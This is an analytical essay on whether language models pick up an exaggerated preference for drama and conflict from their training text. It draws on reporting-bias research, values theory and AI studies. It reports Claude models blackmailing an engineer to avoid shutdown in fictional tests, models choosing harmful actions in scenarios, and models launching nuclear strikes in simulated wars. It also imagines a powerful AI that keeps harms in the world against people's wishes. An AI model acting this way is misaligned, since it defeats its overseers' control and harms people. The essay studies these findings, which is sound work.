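# Is an AI's Taste for Drama a Distortion or a Genuine Human Value for Challenge?

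## How an AI could learn a taste for drama from text

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn mostly from text that people wrote. Along with grammar and facts, they pick up something about what people care about. One worry is that they may also learn a taste for drama, meaning the conflict, crisis, danger and reversals of fortune that hold an audience. News and fiction contain a great deal of drama and most people's days contain very little, so an AI that took its picture of human life from text might favour eventful futures over peaceful ones. People disagree about whether that would be a mistake. An old argument holds that human beings value challenge and stakes in their own lives and would not want a placid utopia.

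### How a model comes to have preferences

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model processes a passage piece by piece, assigning a probability to every possible next piece (a word or part of one). The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly so that the piece that came next gets a higher probability. Developers repeat this over hundreds of billions of words or more. The result is a base model, a program that continues text. Given the first chapter of a murder mystery, it will produce something like a second chapter. Nobody rates outcomes as good or bad during this stage. But predicting what a character will choose, or what a reviewer will praise, takes some grasp of what people care about, and the base model gets that grasp from whatever people happened to write down.

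Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) describes its two usual steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model keeps learning to predict text, now from example answers that developers want it to imitate. Preference optimisation then uses pairs of answers in which a rater preferred one, and makes answers like the preferred one more likely. To find out which step sets a model's opinions, the researchers put 550 value-laden questions to models at intervals during training. Fine-tuning caused most of the change in opinions, and did so quickly. In one small model, fine-tuned on real chatbot conversations, the average probability of a neutral stance on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, mostly within the first tenth of the training. Preference optimisation usually changed little, because the preferred and rejected answers in standard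 datasets tend to express the same values.

Bhatia and colleagues left pretraining out of their study, so it can't show how much the pretraining text matters. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) varied that text and found a large effect. It compared models of 6.9 billion parameters (small by current standards) whose training text differed only in what it contained about AI systems. Given scenarios in which an AI assistant could take an acceptable action or a harmful one, the base model trained on ordinary web text chose the harmful action 45% of the time. Removing most text about AI lowered this to 31%, and adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AIs, roughly 1% of the training text, lowered it to 9%. The gap remained after identical post-training. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless conduct, the rates were 34% for the ordinary model and 9%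 for the one with the added documents.

So pretraining text can shape choices, but adding more text about a behavior doesn't always produce more of that behavior. When Tice and colleagues added documents about badly behaved AIs, harmful choices rose only to 51%, and they didn't rise on questions the documents did not cover. After post-training, that model behaved better than the one trained without the extra documents.

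In earlier tests with fictional scenarios, Anthropic's Claude models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In the company's paper *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) suggest that the model treated the prompt as "the beginning of a dramatic story" and fell back on what pretraining had taught it about AIs in such stories. Consistent with this explanation, further training on documents about Claude's intended character and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. However, these results concern the AI's own conduct, and a model that acts like a character in a dramatic story when the prompt resembles one does not necessarily favour drama in other people's lives.

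Post-training could also add a taste for drama that the base model lacked. If raters compare two sketches of life in 2200, they may well pick the livelier one, and the model then learns to produce livelier sketches. Their choice doesn't show that they would want to live there. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) points out that reducing raters' conflicting judgments to one training signal can hide their differences. That seems a real risk here, since people surely vary in how much excitement they want.

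### Why text overrepresents drama

Reporting bias is the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them. Gordon and Van Durme, in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), demonstrated it with counts from about a trillion words of web text. "Murdered" appeared 2.84 million times, "breathed" 0.73 million and "hugged" 0.61 million. "Was late" appeared about fifteen times as often as "was on time". Gordon and Van Durme attribute the bias to people leaving out what their listeners already know and talking about what interests them.

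Neither reason is specific to bad news. "Won the race" was six times as common as "lost the race", although most races have more losers than winners. Text overrepresents notable events in general, including dramatic ones. The bias also varies by genre, as Gordon and Van Durme note, and training text includes plenty of manuals and computer code, which contain little drama.

News coverage is heavily skewed toward dramatic deaths. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compared 15 causes of death in the United States in 2023 with their coverage in the New York Times, the Washington Post and Fox News. Heart disease and cancer caused 56% of the deaths but got 7% of the coverage. In the New York Times, homicide's share of the coverage was 43 times its share of the deaths. This is partly because news has to be new, and heart disease kills nearly 2,000 Americans every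 day.

Fiction also favors drama. Beauregard, Danforth and Dodds (2025), in *Misrepresentation of Overall and By-Gender Mortality Causes in Film*, used keywords to sort more than 68,000 film deaths from a fan-made database. Heart disease caused about 1% of the deaths they could assign to a man or a woman, compared with about 20% of American deaths in 2021. *Death rates of characters in soap operas on British television* (1997) found that characters in EastEnders died at more than seven times the normal rate. The Independent reported that the rate for Formula One drivers was a little under six times normal. Writers who set out to be hopeful can still be drawn to drama. Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* describes a contest for television scripts about fair and equitable uses of AI, in which the winning script's plot depended on a murder.

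Some of the pull comes from readers, and *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) measured it unusually well. The study used records from Upworthy, a website that chose its headlines by experiment. Editors wrote several headlines for one story, and the site showed each visitor one of them at random. Because the story stayed the same, a difference in clicks came from the wording. Of the 22,743 trials run between January 2013 and April 2015, the team analysed the 12,448 that compared different headlines, with more than 205 million showings. They had registered their hypotheses before they got these data.

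In relative terms, each extra negative word in a headline of average length (about 15 words) raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. The average click rate was 1.39%, so a negative word added about three clicks per 10,000 showings. That effect is small, but a site that always keeps the winning headline repeats this selection for negative words thousands of times.

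The result is about negative words, which are not quite the same thing as drama. In a secondary analysis, words for sadness raised clicks, words for fear lowered them, and words for anger had no clear effect. We wouldn't expect this pattern if readers simply wanted danger and conflict. Robertson and colleagues also caution that clicks do not reveal how readers felt. A click on a headline about a disaster is even weaker evidence that the reader would want to be in one.

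### A false belief and a false weight

Some invented numbers, purely for illustration, make the size of the problem easier to see. Suppose that 5% of days are dramatic, and that people are 40 times likelier to write about a dramatic day than about a quiet one. Take 100 days. The five dramatic ones produce 5 × 40 = 200 units of text and the 95 quiet ones produce 95, so dramatic days make up 200 out of 295 on record, or about 68%. In general, if a share *p* of days is dramatic and people are *k* times likelier to record them, the dramatic share of the record is

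$$\frac{pk}{pk + (1-p)}$$

If *k* is 10 instead of 40, the answer drops to 34%, so the result depends heavily on a factor that nobody has measured using days as the unit. The homicide figure of 43 at least shows that 40 is not unreasonable.

A model that took this record at face value would put the share of dramatic days at about two in three. This belief error can be fixed, because anyone who knows the factor of 40 can divide it out and recover the 5%. Language models already make some corrections of this kind, but unevenly. Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, found that models gave better estimates than the raw text for common things that people seldom mention, but overestimated the very rare. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, tested models on the typical colours of objects and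 concluded that very large ones could overcome some reporting bias from text alone.

Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) found in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* that more data and larger size did not help models trained on captioned images make up for details that captions leave out, such as the number and position of objects. Collecting captions that included these details did help. Even so, it would be surprising if a leading model today were badly wrong about how often murder happens, and such false beliefs are probably the smaller problem.

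The other error, the value error, is a false estimate of how much people want drama. An AI can correct the belief error and still make this one. How often a kind of event appears in text is roughly how often it happens multiplied by how inclined people are to write about it when it does. Correcting the belief error recovers only the first factor. The AI could still mistake the second for a measure of desire and conclude that people must prize dramatic days because they write 40 times as much about them.

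Dramatic days matter to people, but people don't necessarily want them. Gordon and Van Durme observe that reports of forest fires mention the homes destroyed because people value homes, but such reports are not evidence that people value fires. People write about events out of surprise, fear, importance and entertainment, as well as whatever real appetite for adventure they have, so the amount they write about drama doesn't show how much of it comes from that appetite.

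Suppose two models both estimate that 5% of days are dramatic. Asked to plan a town's next century, the first aims for about 5% again, while the second aims for 30% because the biographies and novels in its training text skip the quiet years. Their estimates of frequency are the same, so better data about frequency cannot settle which plan the townspeople would prefer. Such data could even make the problem worse, because a model that learns that drama is rare, and that people still write about it so much, might infer that people want more of it than they get.

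### An AI that keeps humanity alive, slightly wrongly

The value error would matter most in a very powerful AI. Early AI safety researchers stressed that human values are vast and often unspoken, which makes them hard to build into a machine, according to *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). In a classic example, an AI told to make dinner finds the fridge empty and cooks the family cat. A mistaken taste for drama in a powerful AI would be a milder error, but on a much larger scale.

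A faithful preserver would be a powerful AI that keeps humanity going and tries to keep what people value about their lives. An AI that tried to be one could give a single value the wrong weight. It would prevent extinction, cure diseases and keep everyone fed, but it would also leave more rivalry, scarcity and danger in the world than people would choose. It would do this without malice, and a census would not reveal the error. For example, it might leave a border dispute unresolved or hold back a remedy until an epidemic had produced some heroes, because it would consider a century without such things a poor one.

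The worry that text could produce such an AI rests on four premises:

1. The text from which an AI learns overrepresents drama, compared with the lives that people lead.
2. The AI's values inherit this, so that it gives drama more weight than people give it.
3. The AI acts on those values, with enough power to shape how people live.
4. People would be worse off living that way than under an arrangement that gave drama the weight they give it themselves.

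Premise 1 is well supported for news and film, but less so for training text as a whole. Premise 2 is empirically the least certain of the four, and only tests of what models favour can settle it.

The evidence on premise 3 is mixed. Mazeika and colleagues gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 outcomes and asked which state of the world each model would prefer. Larger models chose more consistently, and circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A) fell below 1% in the largest. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) reports the same link between capability and consistency when models choose between real tasks instead of described outcomes.

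A model can rank outcomes consistently without being motivated by them, though. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, measured how each of seven models ranked a set of outcomes. They then gave the models writing and translation tasks framed as a competition, and said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Blind judges preferred the work done for a high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Urging the model to do well, by contrast, produced the better work 76.8% of the time. This is evidence against the idea that current models work harder to bring about the futures they rank highly. It matters less in the preservation scenario, where the AI's job is to choose between futures and its ranking is the decision.

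The old argument about utopia is an objection to Premise 4. If people want more difficulty and risk than they now have, an AI that erred towards drama might benefit them by accident. But that would be true only if the extra drama were the kind people want, such as a chess final, rather than a famine.

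## Drama, eventfulness, challenge and stakes told apart

People might call both a chess final and a famine dramatic, but the two have little in common beyond their ability to hold an audience. People disagree about whether humans want drama partly because they use the word for several different things.

Drama, as in section one, means conflict, danger and similar elements that hold an audience's attention. Eventfulness is how much happens and changes in a life or a society, whether good or bad. Some scholars of narrative use the word differently, for whatever gives a story its point. A challenge is a difficult task that a person takes on and can meet with skill and effort. Stakes are what a person stands to gain or lose from an outcome.

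A mountain rescue has all four, at least for the rescuers. Other cases separate them:

| Case | Drama | Eventfulness | Challenge | Stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A club chess player working on a hard endgame | Little | Little | High | Low |
| A hostage held for months | High | Often little | Little | High |
| A traveller spending a comfortable year in twenty countries | Little | High | Little | Low |
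| A parent at the bed of a seriously ill child | Some | Little | Little | Very high |

People following the hostage's case in the news get far more excitement from it than the hostage does, because months in one room are mostly dull. Those months are also very hard to bear, but the hostage didn't choose the difficulty and usually can't end it by skill, so it isn't a challenge in the sense defined here.

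The parent would give almost anything to end the danger, but would not choose to have had no child, even though they would then have had nothing to lose. So the claim that people want stakes is ambiguous. Someone who says that a life without stakes would be empty may mean that people need things they care about, and a peaceful world has plenty of those. Or they may mean that those things must be in real danger, which is a much stronger claim, and the parent's case counts against it.

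Challenge has the narrowest definition of the four, because it requires a difficulty that skill or effort can help overcome and that the person has agreed to face. Winning a lottery doesn't qualify because no skill helps, and a forced march doesn't because the prisoners did not agree to it. The philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game partly as voluntarily accepting unnecessary obstacles. Outside games, consent is often partial. A woman who loses a leg in an accident and then trains for a marathon chose the marathon, and may be very glad she did, but she did not choose the accident. An AI that noticed only that the accident led to the marathon might wrongly conclude that such accidents are good for people.

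### What makes an event worth telling

The dispute depends on the difference between what interests an observer and what is good for the person living through it. These sometimes coincide, as in a close match that both teams enjoy. But a hostage crisis can grip an audience while being terrible for the hostages. An afternoon with an old friend can be among the best of the year without being newsworthy. If people choose which events to write about by how interesting they are, the amount of drama in text mostly reflects what interests observers.

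Research on storytelling supports this. The linguist William Labov, at first with Joshua Waletzky in the 1960s, recorded and studied the stories people told about their own lives. People normally take turns in conversation, but a storyteller needs several turns to finish. Labov defines a "reportable" event as one that justifies giving the speaker those extra turns. The most reportable event in a story is the least common and has the greatest effect on the needs and desires of the people in it. According to Labov, events involving death, sex or moral indignation are almost always reportable.

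The definition depends on the size of the effect, not on whether it is good or bad, so a rescue and a drowning could be equally reportable.

Labov's main example is a story that Harold Shambaugh told in Columbus, Ohio, in 1970. Shambaugh was drinking with shipmates in a South American bar when a Norwegian sailor accused him of sitting with the sailor's woman. Shambaugh shoved him and told him to go away. The next thing Shambaugh knew, he was on the floor covered in blood, and somebody was telling him not to move his head because his throat was cut. The story takes twelve short lines. When Labov retells it, about a third of any audience gasps at the end.

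None of this suggests that Shambaugh was glad it happened. He concluded that the next time he shoved someone, he would stand up and hit him. He may well have enjoyed telling the story later, but he could still have wished that the sailor had stayed at his own table.

It is unclear how far this generalises. Labov concedes that one can rarely prove anything in the study of narrative, and the evidence about gripping stories comes largely from watching audiences react. Johnstone (2016), in *‘Oral versions of personal experience’*, reports the common criticism that Labov's model favours one genre of story and underplays the role of listeners and context. Much everyday talk is less sensational. *Tellability*, a survey of later research, describes Harvey Sacks's work on how people make ordinary events worth telling, and Elinor Ochs and Lisa Capps's work on partners who reluctantly list what they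 did when questioned about their day.

Even for ordinary events, though, whether a story is worth telling depends on the listener. Sacks compared a story to local news, which has to be new to whoever is hearing it. The psychologist Jerome Bruner held that something in a story has to depart from the expected course of events for it to be worth telling. A day that goes as expected fails Bruner's test, whether it is pleasant or miserable.

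The survey also cites Marie-Laure Ryan's argument that events make better stories when they could have turned out in more ways. A character's success is worth telling because the character might have failed. Challenges also have uncertain outcomes, since a task that nobody could fail would not be difficult. People who pick events for their uncertainty will therefore pick some challenges as well as disasters, and an AI that learned from their stories could end up favouring challenges, disasters or both.

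Text also contains evidence that can partly correct the bias. Labov uses "evaluation" to mean the information in a story about what an event meant for people's needs and desires, and argues that narrators supply it by comparing what happened with what might have happened. So although people choose events to recount because they are interesting, they often make clear whether they wish things had gone differently. A model that learns from whole stories has evidence that people don't want their throats cut. It would make the value error described in section one (treating how often people write about drama as a measure of how much they want it) only if it gave that evidence too little weight, which is possible but not inevitable.

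Observers' interest has some value of its own. Wirz, Eden and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond pleasurable and meaningful*, propose that viewers sometimes seek unpleasant emotions for their own sake, as a contrast to everyday life, which might explain the appeal of horror films with no deeper meaning. They tracked the Netflix viewing of 28 students for ten days and ran larger surveys. Viewers reported higher well-being after watching entertainment they found varied, novel and interesting, but this is a correlation, and it overlapped with finding the entertainment meaningful. Even if watching drama does improve people's lives, a horror film provides that benefit without anyone living through the plot, so the benefit gives an AI no reason to arrange real danger.

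### Who bears the cost

The heroes of a war get a story out of it, but most other people only suffer loss. Anyone who argues that struggle enriches human life therefore has to say whose lives it enriches and who is harmed.

Shambaugh's story, for example, leaves out a death. Labov questioned him afterward and learned that the knife had missed the jugular vein, and that one of Shambaugh's friends had then hit the Norwegian sailor with a chair and killed him. Labov suggests that the sailor may have felt he had a legitimate complaint, and that his version would have started earlier in the evening.

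*Tellability* cites Neal Norrick, who found that an event can be too slight to tell, but also too intimate or frightening. It also cites a study by Smith and Sparkes of a man who became disabled after an accident. His account of his life at first had an acceptable plot, but it later became what the researchers call a "chaos narrative", which people prefer not to hear and find hard to listen to.

If this is common, then text leaves out some of the worst days as well as most of the quiet ones. Suppose a siege kills 1,000 of a town's 10,000 people, and 20 survivors later publish memoirs. The dead can't give their accounts, and the 20 who did were probably people who could make what happened bearable to read. The other 8,980 survivors may have very different memories. An AI that relied on the memoirs could underestimate how bad the siege was, as well as overestimate how much people want such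 things. Other records would help correct this. For example, *Differences in prevalence rates of PTSD in various European countries* partly attributes differences in how common post-traumatic stress disorder is to exposure to war, and studies of this kind include people whether or not they have a good story to tell.

The same problem can arise with real challenges. A doctor who chose and trained for the job may find an epidemic the most absorbing work of a lifetime, but the patients did not choose to be ill. In chess, the loser also agreed to play. So before counting a challenge as a benefit, we would want to know whether it depends on harm to people who never took it on. By that standard, the epidemic is still a disaster, however much some doctors gained from it.

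### Stimulation and security

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz developed a theory of values that gives these notions a rough counterpart in survey data. In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (2003), he treats values as desirable goals that guide people across many situations, and sorts them into ten types. One is stimulation, defined as "excitement, novelty, and challenge in life". Another is security, defined as the safety, harmony and stability of society, relationships and oneself.

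Researchers measure these values by giving people short descriptions of a person and asking, "How much like you is this person?" The six possible answers run from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". One person described thinks excitement in life is important, and another avoids anything that might endanger their safety. Some people say that nearly every description is like them, so Schwartz recommends correcting for each person's average answer. The corrected scores show how important a value is to someone relative to their other values. The worry about AI also concerns relative importance, since overweighting a real value means giving it more importance, compared with other values, than people do.

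Schwartz arranges the ten values in a circle, with similar motives side by side and conflicting ones far apart. Stimulation is on the openness to change side, opposite security, conformity and tradition. Schwartz (2022) writes that people everywhere experience a conflict between the two sides.

But "opposite" overstates the divide between people who want excitement and people who want safety, since plenty of people evidently want both. In one study, Israeli students filled in two values questionnaires, and the correlation between security on one and stimulation on the other was −0.30, where −1 would be perfect opposition. Correcting for each person's average answer tends by itself to push such correlations below zero.

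Schwartz notes in *Basic Human Values* that people who suffer economic hardship and social upheaval value security more than people who live in relative comfort and safety. This is some evidence of how people who live through upheaval see it. It is also a reason to be cautious about the answers of comfortable people, who may rate safety low partly because they have never had to do without it.

The main difficulty in applying stimulation to the question of drama is that it combines things that the cases above separate. Novelty is close to eventfulness, challenge is named outright, and excitement could come from a hard climb or from a riot. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) considered splitting the value into excitement, novelty and challenge, but kept it whole because answers to the three kinds of question clustered together. This shows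 that people who want one of these tend to want the others, but the three could still be distinct, just as height and foot size are distinct even though they are correlated.

In the older questionnaires, the questions meant to capture challenge were about being daring, taking risks and seeking adventure. A cautious person who loves difficult chess problems could therefore score lower than a reckless person with no patience for practice. The 2012 revision then replaced "challenge" with "change" in the definition of stimulation and put an item about learning things and improving one's abilities under a different value, self-direction. Looking at both values would give a better measure of how much people value challenge, but still only a rough one.

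The 2012 revision also divides security into personal and societal security, citing an earlier study in Italy, Spain and Germany. In that study, concern for a stable society strongly predicted the belief that immigration has bad consequences, while concern for one's own safety didn't predict it at all. A mountaineer might care little about personal safety and a great deal about living in a country at peace, so a high score for stimulation is weak evidence that someone wants an unstable society. Security is also distinct from contentment, since the question closest to contentment, about being satisfied with what one has, belongs to a different value, humility.

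AI researchers who use Schwartz's theory of values have also adopted its category of stimulation, which combines excitement, novelty and challenge. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) extracted patterns of activity inside language models for each of Schwartz's ten values and found that adding a pattern made a model express that value more. Each value had two partly overlapping patterns, one taken from answers given without any instruction about values and the other from answers given when the model was told to put that value first. Neither pattern for stimulation separates excitement from novelty or challenge, so someone who strengthened one would not know which of the three the model had come to favour.

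### What each side has to show

Both sides could agree that an AI prefers livelier futures to quieter ones. Those who call the preference a distortion have to show that it is a preference for drama. They could ask the AI to choose between two island communities that build and race difficult boats, identical except that on one island a feud between families sometimes ends in a killing. An AI that preferred the island with the feud would be favouring conflict that adds nothing to the challenge. The evidence would be stronger if the preference weakened once the AI was told that nobody outside the island would ever hear of the feud, since that would not change the islanders' lives.

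Those who call the preference a genuine human value have to show that it is a preference for challenge. If it is, the AI should choose the peaceful island with difficult boats over an equally peaceful one where everything is easy. It should lose interest when a ruler forces the islanders to race, or when the racing depends on harming people who never agreed to it. It should also see value in the chess player's evening, even though that evening would make a poor story.

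The results might not clearly support either side. An AI could favour both the boats and the feud, and the question would then be how much weight it gives each. It could also just like novelty, and so enjoy a year of comfortable travel as much as either island. A high score for stimulation would fit all of these cases.

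## What language models favour when tested

Simulated wars have given the most alarming results so far. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had language models run eight nations for 14 simulated days. The nations were named after colours and loosely resembled real countries. Orange, for example, wanted its historic borders back and was willing to invade its neighbours. Each day, the model playing a nation wrote down private reasoning, then chose up to three actions from a list of 27 that ranged from peace talks to a full nuclear attack. It could send any number of messages. One model played all eight nations in each game. The researchers tested five models, with ten games from each of three starting points, which were a neutral scenario, an invasion and a cyberattack.

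Four of the models were finished assistants. The fifth, GPT-4-Base, was a base model, and about 7% of its actions were nuclear strikes. Its post-trained counterpart, GPT-4, never launched one, and neither did Claude 2.0. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat launched them in roughly one or two of every thousand actions. All five models built up their armed forces, although disarming would have improved a nation's stability and reputation under the rules. None became significantly more peaceful as the game went on. People in comparable wargames tend to be more cautious, according to earlier research that Rivera and colleagues cite.

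GPT-4-Base also produced the strangest reasoning. It explained one full nuclear attack with "We have it! Let's use it." and another with a wish for world peace. On one turn, it chose a defence agreement and started peace talks, even though its private reasoning was the opening text of *Star Wars*, which might otherwise suggest that it had absorbed a taste for drama. On other turns, its reasoning was "blahblah blahblah blah" or a copy of the instructions.

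Rivera and colleagues suggest that models may escalate because scholars of international relations write more about how conflicts grow than about how they calm down. They did not test this. If they are right, the escalation would be a clear case of the value error from section one, since many of those scholars presumably study escalation hoping to prevent it.

### How often chance would go nuclear

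Two of the 27 actions are nuclear, so a player choosing at random would pick a nuclear action 7.4% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-4-Base did. The table makes the same comparison for other kinds of action, using the games with a neutral start.

| Kind of action | Options on the list | Blind choice | GPT-4-Base | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear strike | 2 | 7.4% | 7.1% | 0.2% | 0% |
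| Conventional violence | 4 | 14.8% | 5.7% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Non-violent escalation | 6 | 22.2% | 11.6% | 11.0% | 4.8% |
| Everything else | 15 | 55.6% | 75.7% | 86.8% | 95.2% |

GPT-4-Base chose invasions, blockades and other conventional violence less than half as often as a player choosing at random would, which is odd if it had a taste for conflict. Rivera and colleagues describe its choices as "much closer to even" than those of the other models, and they had expected a base model to give less precise answers. The model sometimes gave "blahblah" as its strategy, so it may not really have been playing the game.

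Chance doesn't seem to explain everything, though. The models used the two nuclear options more than the four conventional ones combined, and the true chance figure is probably lower than 7.4%, because nations without nuclear weapons couldn't launch any. The remaining pull toward the nuclear options could be a taste for catastrophe or something more mundane, such as a habit of picking from the end of a list, which is where the paper's list of actions puts them.

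The scoring makes all the models look more warlike than they were, because it gives escalation more weight than de-escalation. An action that calms things down scores −2, a military exercise scores 4 and a nuclear strike scores 60, so a nation that opens two sets of peace talks and holds one exercise scores zero. Choosing actions at random from the list would average about 12 points per action. The published totals work out to averages of about 7 for GPT-4-Base, about 4 for GPT-3.5 and between 1 and 2 for GPT-4. Scoring below the random average doesn't make a model safe to trust with nuclear weapons, but on this measure none of the models was drawn to conflict.

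Elbaum and Panter (2025) test the role of chance more directly in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*. They ran a version of the same wargame with one small model, Mistral-7B, and varied its temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks something other than the most likely next word. The average escalation score was 6.37 at the usual temperature of 1. It fell by 48%, to 3.33, at a temperature close to zero, where the model nearly always picks the most likely word.

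That result is hard to reconcile with a taste for conflict, because removing the randomness should have made any lean toward escalation easier to see. Instead, a good part of the aggression seems to have come from unlikely choices, which raise the score because the scale has much more room at the top than at the bottom.

Elbaum and Panter also replaced the original game's request for private thoughts about the nation's situation with a request for thoughts about "de-escalation strategies to reduce risk". This cut the average score by 57%, to 2.76, and eliminated the already rare nuclear strikes. Adding a 50-word summary of research on escalation lowered the score by about 8%. This is slight evidence against the idea that reading about escalation makes models escalate, although reading something in a prompt is very different from training on it.

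The tendency can't be very deep if adding one sentence of instruction shrinks it by more than half. But some of it remains even with that instruction, when the score on the last day averaged 6.5, compared with 11.1 without it, and the reduction depends on someone thinking to add the sentence.

### Games that punish concessions

Newer models did no better in a harsher game. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 simulated nuclear crises between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. In each one, two models led rival powers and chose their moves at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. No model ever chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing badly. The mildest move any model made was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which accounted for 6.9% of choices. In 95% of the games, at least one side used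 a tactical nuclear weapon.

The rules explain much of this. Each turn, the side that took the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. A leader who made a concession would therefore normally lose territory, and no rule rewarded sparing lives. The briefings also encouraged escalation. One warned that allies would defect if the leader backed down, and another said that the side that struck first would probably survive while the side that hesitated faced "total annihilation". The models saw the options as verbal descriptions without numbers, but they could see from earlier turns which actions had gained territory. Anyone trying to win this game would avoid concessions, even if they preferred peace.

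GPT-5.2's results fit this explanation best. In games without a deadline, it usually went no further than moving nuclear weapons forward as a show of strength, and it lost all four of its games against the other two models. When it played against itself, neither side did more in 40 turns than announce that it was considering nuclear weapons. It was far more aggressive in games with a deadline, where waiting meant losing. It typically went as far as threatening a strategic nuclear attack, and it won six of eight games. A model that liked drama would have had plenty of time to escalate in the games without a deadline.

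The rules can't fully explain the models' choices, because models behaved differently under the same rules. Gemini was the only model that deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, on the fourth turn of the scenario that urged leaders to strike first. It also wrote a good deal about using its reputation for unpredictability. One of the two leaders was described as unpredictable and prone to dramatic gestures, so the role explains some of this behaviour. Payne replies that every model played both leaders and kept its own style in each role. This is a fair reply, and Gemini may have had more of a taste for brinkmanship than the others.

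Payne suggests two explanations for the lack of concessions. Training may have left the models able to escalate but not to give in, or the models may have assumed that any concession would ruin their reputation. Running the same game with rules that rewarded a settlement would help to distinguish a taste for conflict from a wish to win. The older wargame hints at a wish to win, because GPT-3.5 chose significantly fewer violent and nuclear actions when Rivera and colleagues removed the nations' goals.

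### Tamer stories than people write

Language models write much tamer stories than people do. If training on fiction gave them a taste for drama, their own stories should be more dramatic than they are.

For *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?*, Tian, Huang and colleagues (2024) collected Wikipedia synopses of 819 recent films, leaving out the best-known ones. They disguised the names, gave GPT-4 each film's title, genre and opening situation, and had it write a synopsis. Trained readers then sorted 440 of the synopses by the shape of the plot. Stories in which the hero's fortunes decline steadily made up 14.6% of the human synopses and 1.3% of GPT-4's. Stories in which they fall, recover and fall again made up 9.3% of the human synopses and 1.7% of GPT-4's. Steady rises were more common in GPT-4's synopses, at 13.0% compared with 4.4% of the human ones.

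GPT-4 also placed the major setback and the climax earlier than human writers did, which left less room for both events. Its main characters had milder emotions than the human writers' characters, and the difference grew in the second half of the story.

Films are an odd standard of comparison because they are so much more dramatic than life. In more than half of GPT-4's plots, a character gets into serious trouble and then gets out again, which was also the most common plot shape among the human synopses. A model could write far gentler plots than Hollywood does and still greatly overestimate how much trouble people want in their own lives.

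Rettberg and Wigers (2025), in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, found that a model's stories tended to be placid. They asked OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini for 50 stories for each of 236 countries, changing only the nationality in a one-line request. Most of the 11,800 stories had much the same plot. Someone lives in a small town or village, or comes home to one, and finds that the community has a problem, such as a drought, a developer or young people who have forgotten the old ways. The hero solves it by organising a festival or something similar. The most common word was "heart", but there was hardly any romance, and real conflicts appeared only in softened form.

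As this report uses the terms, those stories have little drama or eventfulness. They do contain a challenge, since organising a village takes some effort, but the hero seldom seems likely to fail. Rettberg and Wigers used a bare request to see what the model does when nobody steers it. One such request to one model can't show how models write in general, and they point out that writers who work with a model at length get far more interesting results.

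More recent models have the same weakness, at least on one measure of tension. In *Spoiler Alert*, Sui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) stop a story after each sentence, have a language model write 100 possible endings, and score that point by the share of endings that don't match what really happens. Short stories from the New Yorker averaged 0.765. Stories by the ten models that led a popular creative-writing benchmark averaged 0.630, below two collections of amateur fiction. The gap was much wider in the last fifth of the story, where the New Yorker stories averaged 0.607 and the models' stories averaged 0.215, meaning that nearly four out of five guesses about how a model's story would end were right.

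The score measures uncertainty, which is only one part of drama, so a quiet story about a marriage could score higher than a war story with an obvious ending. The guesses also come from a language model, which may predict another model's plots more easily than a human reader would. However, five expert readers rated the tension in some of the stories, and their ratings broadly agreed with the scores, though they rated only six stories.

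Sui and colleagues also looked at how a model judges fiction, which may reflect its preferences better than the fiction it writes. Claude Sonnet 4, the benchmark's judge, gave GPT-5.2's stories 83.8 out of 100 and the New Yorker's 78.6. These scores don't show that the judge prefers calm, because none of the benchmark's 22 criteria is about tension. According to Sui and colleagues, AI judges that do score tension tend to reward its surface signs, such as urgent language, without checking whether the story withholds anything.

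An earlier experiment on retelling points the other way. In *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments* (2023), Acerbi and Stubbersfield had an early version of ChatGPT shorten stories and then shorten its own versions. Like people in earlier studies that used the same materials, the model was more likely to keep negative and threatening details than other details. It also favoured social information and details that fitted gender stereotypes, so its preference was not specific to danger.

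The result makes sense if the model had learned which parts of a story people find worth repeating. It could learn this without wanting such things to happen. The result shows that a post-trained model can keep some of its training text's bias toward dramatic material, even if the stories it writes are about village festivals.

### What models say they value

Questions about values avoid some of the problems with stories, because nobody expects the answers to be entertaining. In *Value Portrait*, Han, Choi and colleagues (2025) started from 104 real questions that people had put to chatbots, online forums and an advice column. They had GPT-4o write five answers to each. Then 681 people rated how close answers were to their own thoughts and filled in one of Schwartz's values questionnaires. From this, the researchers worked out which answers appeal to people who care about security or power,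 for example. They then asked 44 language models to rate the same answers in the same way.

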